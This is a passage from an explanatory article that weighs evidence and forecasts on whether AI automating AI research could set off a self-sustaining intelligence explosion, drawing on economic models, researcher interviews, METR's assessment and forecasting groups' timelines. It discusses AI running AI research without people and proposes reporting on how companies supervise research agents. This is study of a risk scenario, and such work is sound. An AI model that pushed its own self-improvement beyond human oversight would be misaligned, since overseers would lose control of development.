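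The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest models. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages while labour's share of spending fell, which is what one would expect if companies were replacing labour with compute. But the largest models grew so quickly that a single experiment at their scale became more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves and the largest model needs ten times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. In the second version, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute even though its price rose faster than wages, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

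Choosing between the versions depends on whether researchers must test ideas at nearly full size, and the 27 data points can't show that. The figures for the companies' research compute are also mostly guesses. Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but assuming a fixed ratio also means that the number of full-size experiments never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

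Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two sources may count different things as training, but the gap shows how little outsiders know. The 2026 paper, which Whitfill and Wu also worked on, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

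### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth (2025), in a paper for the research organisation Forethought, imagine the equivalent of millions of top human researchers working on AI. Such a workforce might run different experiments from the ones people run. The main reply to the compute objection, as Whitfill and Wu describe it, is that more labour can replace some experiments by designing and selecting the rest more carefully, and by working out ideas on small models first. They refer readers to Davidson's summary of the debate.

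Their second model includes a number, x, for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. A company whose research compute equals the compute for its largest model can run one full-size experiment. If it can learn the same from experiments a thousandth of that size, it can run 1,000 of them. Whitfill and Wu keep x constant, and a constant x has no effect on whether an explosion happens. The reply is, in effect, that AI would keep raising x.

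The reply seems right that labour can reduce the need for experiments. Lin and colleagues' method, which replaced most real training runs with predictions, is some evidence for this on a small scale, though gains found in small models don't always survive in larger ones. But nobody has shown that the savings can keep growing as fast as the number of AI researchers.

Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as follows:

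C = min(A, T) × T

With A and T both at 100, C is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T grows too. The example is based on research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms have mostly improved in ways that help at large scale. But companies may have looked for such algorithms because they expected to have more compute each year. An AI restricted to a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that work well on that number.

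### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects by drawing AI development as a set of arrows between quantities. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity it points to when the quantity it starts from rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total is the sum of the loops' strengths. In the basic version, better algorithms affect the search for further ones directly, by making them easier or harder to find, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI that helps with the search. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1.

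After some rearranging, the condition is

(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

The first factor is the λ/β of the earlier model, which the paper sets at 1. For the third, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points per doubling. The paper assumes that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The second factor is largely unknown, but for the loop to sustain itself, it must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so researchers at Anthropic would have to get about 15% more done with the newer model.

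Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff now get four times as much done, as they said in the poll about Claude Mythos Preview, the gain per point is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

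The 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold gain applies only to people's own work, and research also depends on compute. By one estimate the paper lists, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies the total by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which works out to only 3% per point.

But the figure is an average over more than a year, and the feedback could be much stronger now than at the start. By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model claimed twice the productivity they had reported with Mythos 5. If research effort had doubled, and the two models were less than 4.5 points apart, the step from Mythos 5 to the newer model would have exceeded the threshold. The polls are too weak to establish this, but they show why companies would need to measure the effect of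 each new model, as the paper recommends. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a July note on the project, identifies the effect of better models on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link, and METR can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out money. More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and these improve the models further. This feedback adds to the loop through algorithms, so the total can exceed 1 even if neither part does. At 9% per point, the loop through algorithms reaches a little over half of what is needed. More training compute could supply the rest if each point on the index raised a company's budget by about 7%. But building data centres takes much longer than changing software, and local opposition can stop it. At least 20 US data centre projects were cancelled after such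 opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### Naam's larger gap

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress and thinks AI will eventually improve itself autonomously, but he does not think this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

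Much of the disagreement between Naam's estimate and the comparison of 9% with 15% could come from how one converts people's productivity into the progress of a whole company. Naam's estimate may sound much more pessimistic, because the gap between 9% and 15% is less than twofold. But if labour counts for only a third of research effort, as in the calculation above, the gain is 3% per point and the gap is about fivefold.

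Some of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 15 minutes, and he finds no clear increase in this length over the first seven months of 2026. A rule of thumb based on the capabilities index would predict a length of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam concludes that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest.

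The gap is too large to ignore, but it may overstate the models' weakness. Researchers might step in when an agent could have recovered by itself. They may also give better models harder tasks, which would keep the success rate flat even as the models improved.

He also points out that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, the exponent is ln 1.6 / ln 124, or about 0.1, so doubling the tokens yields only 7% more experiments. We would expect this if chips were the limit. But if the reply about better-chosen experiments is right, agents could also make each experiment more informative, which a count of experiments wouldn't show.

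### How much do more agents help?

The loop in Jones's model depends on AI researchers multiplying, so it matters how much each additional one contributes, which the exponent λ measures. In his follow-up article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam says published models make optimistic assumptions about λ. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, or a λ of about 1.4. Whitfill and Wu allow a λ of at most 1.

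Naam thinks the experiments with larger teams of agents show logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100 did. The effective λ then falls towards zero as the number of agents grows, and the loop gradually slows down for any positive β.

A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe supports the same conclusion. It compared agents with people at speeding up NanoGPT training. Each 1% speed-up by people cost an estimated $2,500. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about what a well-organised group could do.

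OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, seems to support the other side. About 10,000 agents working at once solved it in 88 hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to this kind of mathematics, because great persistence can uncover many easy gains in both. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed. To find that out, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to smaller groups. Even if the additional agents helped a lot, the result might not carry over to training code, since a proof is easier to check.

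### Growth spurts

Even a loop that exceeds the threshold may not do so for long. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training has two necessary parts whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two parts each take 50 units of compute and AI makes the second one 100 times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency almost doubles, but further gains in the second part can barely improve it more. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of hours. Some parts also have natural limits, such as the maximum speed of the chips.

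Because AI is likely to help most with work that is easy to check, progress could be fast at first and then slow down, unless AI also starts to help with the rest. For similar reasons, Cunningham and colleagues think models could accelerate at coding and mathematics before less well-defined work. But an AI good only at narrow optimisation might still find an algorithm that makes models better at everything, for example by letting them learn from much less data.

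A temporary spurt can look at first like the start of a self-sustaining loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) independently derives a closely related threshold and shows that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop has crossed it. A company with more resources moves faster whether or not its loop sustains itself, and delays in the feedback can temporarily hide whether it does.

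METR's results for Anthropic don't establish a self-sustaining loop, which by definition requires progress to speed up even when training compute isn't growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute did keep growing. *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports a related objection that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

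## Surveys and forecasts

METR's assessment covers one company, and the economic models depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, so researchers can still only forecast whether coding agents will go on to run AI research without people. In the published forecasts, the main disagreement is over how much will follow from a model's skill at coding.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Seven had written papers on the subject, eight came from relevant conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities and five worked elsewhere. The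 sample wasn't random, and people who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to accept, so the counts describe only these 25 people.

Seventeen participants expected AI systems to get better at programming first, then work more independently, and eventually make scientific discoveries. One researcher at a frontier company said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research). This is the strongest version of the claim that skill at writing ordinary software carries over to training code. But 15 participants, including some optimists, distinguished carrying out research from having ideas for it, and they often expected ideas to be harder. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, since a model can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad.

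All but two of the 25 participants were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion, and only two clearly rejected the premise that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the 25 interviews contain doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) therefore overstated the findings when it reported that all but two thought automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The interviewers also asked participants to imagine exponential growth that eventually continues without people, which is a milder definition than the one Cunningham and colleagues use because it doesn't require capabilities to become infinite.

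Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies had seen earlier objections fail first-hand, but they also have a commercial interest, and some participants pointed out that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Academics face the opposite pressure. One PhD student said that anyone who raises such scenarios at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

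The researchers also named milestones that would change their minds, and models have since passed some of them or come close. A professor in China wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of correct code, because a model that could do that could rewrite most of PyTorch, a library that many training scripts use. The Bun port covered more than 50 times as many lines, with 19 known faults. Another researcher wanted a time horizon of 40 hours and guessed it would take five more doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of that schedule.

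Milestones that involve new ideas are harder to judge. The PhD student who worried most about ideas asked for an AI system that proposes a new approach to post-training and verifies that it works at 30 billion parameters. Anthropic's agents have since found good post-training methods for ten alignment failures, but they worked on small models and relied heavily on published work.

### The CSET workshop

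The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the question in July 2025. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off as AI did more of the research. Some observers see today's use of AI as a step towards full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. CSET found that these views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works. It therefore warned that new data might not settle the disagreement and that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect in advance or rule out.

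An example from Hyperdimensional helps explain why. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds one "nine" to a model's reliability, taking it from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. People who expect diminishing returns will point out that further nines soon require an astronomical amount of compute, while optimists will reply that research also makes compute go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that human-led research makes a company's training about four times as efficient every year. At that rate, the same chips could do ten times as much about every 20 months, so a model would gain another nine in that time without new hardware.

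Both people can accept all of these numbers, but they disagree about whether AI researchers would raise the factor of four or only stop it from falling as ideas get harder to find. Steady progress over the next year would fit either view.

### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, treats coding as a separate milestone. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so valuable for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. An automated coder may still need people to decide which experiments are worth the compute.

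The forecast for this milestone relies on METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better software, an automated coder would require. The estimate depends heavily on how long a horizon one thinks is enough. In a simplified example, a horizon that starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months would reach 160 hours, about a month of human work, after 13 months. It would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of work, after 28 months.

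The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. An important reason was that the new model assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The August 2026 update shortened the timelines only slightly. METR's assessment three months later measured this kind of early speed-up, so it is direct evidence about the assumption behind the later dates.

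### Forecasts from people at AI companies

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher capable of making progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and that it says it is "making strong progress". A target doesn't show how likely success is, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in appearing to be on schedule. It announced on time that it had met its previous goal, the automated intern, but it relied on its own measurements, and people still intervened often.

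Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some tentative extrapolations point to the automation of months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. The more than 20 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose employers compete to sell AI. Most of the others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are at universities or research organisations. By comparison, METR's earlier pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, started from the premise that agents might match people on months-long research projects "in under a decade".

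Chan and colleagues also consider what would happen after full automation. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, above the threshold of 1 at which progress accelerates by itself. If the returns stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster within about a year and a half.

That projection is very sensitive to how well extra research effort adds up. In Jones's formula from the economic models, progress becomes ten times faster after

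log₂ 10 / (λ − β)

doublings of software efficiency. If λ is 1.4, that takes 5 doublings with returns of 1.9 and 14 with returns of 1.2. If λ is only 0.6, it takes 12 and 33. Software would run into other limits long before 33 doublings, which would cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of more than eight billion.

Chan and colleagues identify other obstacles. They expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and they note that a large training run can take three months or more. Models can learn from their own attempts where a program can check the result, and better training methods could shorten the runs, but nobody knows how much either would help. Chan and colleagues also think that productivity gains from AI haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting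 close.

### Revisions after METR's assessment

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, and within a week the AI Futures Project had changed its forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company reaches this milestone, which is well beyond the automated coder, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress in the group, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

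METR estimates that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the doubled pace divided by the 1.2 times pace expected without AI's extra help. This speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The size of the acceleration surprised many specialists, including METR's own team. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote CSET's workshop report, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz also reports that Kokotajlo had put the chance of benchmark trends like the recent ones at only about 4%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, now expects very rapid progress very soon and has called for a pause.

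Mowshowitz changed his own view only a little. He thinks people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing this kind of acceleration. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some forecasters now treat what is only a serious possibility as a baseline. Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, reached similar dates by extrapolating Anthropic's record of how much research Claude leads.

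| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Connection to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Forecasting group |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, somewhat under 50% | Independent blogger |
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 | Extrapolates Anthropic's figures |
| Todd | Near-full automation there | End of 2027, "plausibly" | Extrapolates Anthropic's figures |
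| OpenAI | AI researcher | March 2028 (target) | Sells AI models |
| Chan and colleagues | Months-long projects automated | Mid-2028 (tentative) | Some authors work at AI companies |

Several of these dates rest on the same few figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Todd's extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to hand over to AI as the first. A straight line through Anthropic's figures for February and August would pass 50% in early 2027 and reach 100% about a year later. But if people keep deciding what to try, the line could flatten well before 100%.

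The older forecasts are also consistent with METR's uncertainty. METR wouldn't be surprised if progress at Anthropic had really sped up by a factor of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected. A forecaster who moves a date by three years on this evidence is relying heavily on METR's central estimate, or on METR's judgment about the evidence that Anthropic removed.

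### Why Naam didn't move

Ramez Naam argued in September that the feedback loop was far too weak to sustain itself, and he kept that view after reading METR's findings. His main reason, given in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that real work inside AI companies appears much harder for models than benchmarks are. Google's figures imply a task length of about 9 minutes at an 80% success rate. For OpenAI, he gets about 16 minutes at the same rate, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

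A 33-fold gap would matter less if performance on real work were improving at the benchmark's rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months the companies would close the gap in about 20 months. Naam therefore emphasizes the growth rate. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly than either the extrapolated METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, and the gap will widen if that continues.

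This is a better reason for doubt than a general distrust of benchmarks, because it comes from the work that people want to automate. But the figures have a weakness described earlier: researchers may give better models harder tasks. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so the figures don't contradict it.

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and agents. Spending on agents is hard to classify because it increases inputs and also lets AI do more of the research. Imas and Garicano's analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

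### What companies could report

Nearly all participants in the 2025 interviews favoured more transparency, but they were divided over fixed limits on automated research. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view on release expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. One interviewee suggested measuring uplift directly inside frontier companies, which METR has now done at one of them. CSET considers existing benchmarks insufficient for tracking the automation of AI research. It wants companies to collect indicators more systematically, because the public now depends on patchy, voluntary releases.

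Because companies don't report systematically on automation, as Sarma and colleagues found, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports, to themselves and to outside auditors. The reports could include:

- how the research budget divides between people, compute for experiments and compute for AI agents
- what share of research contributions AI systems make, and how quickly algorithms become more efficient
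- how far compute, data, long training runs and tasks that only people can do hold back progress
- how a company decides to give its research agents more access, how it supervises them, and what incidents occur

The first item would help replace some of the guesses in the economic models, such as the ratio of research compute to training compute that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. Economists could then better estimate the returns to research and test whether companies can replace experiments with labour.

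OpenAI has since published one measure that is closer to the finished product. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, it released a record of how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the measure to help pace development. Perplexity is another way to express the loss L from a training script:

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, as if the model had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity shows whether models have improved at predicting text, which a count of code or experiments does not. But it also falls when a company trains with more compute, and companies that use different text or tokens can't compare their numbers directly. Outsiders would also need the compute figures to tell how much of an improvement came from research, and a record of where the ideas came from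 to tell how much of that research AI did.
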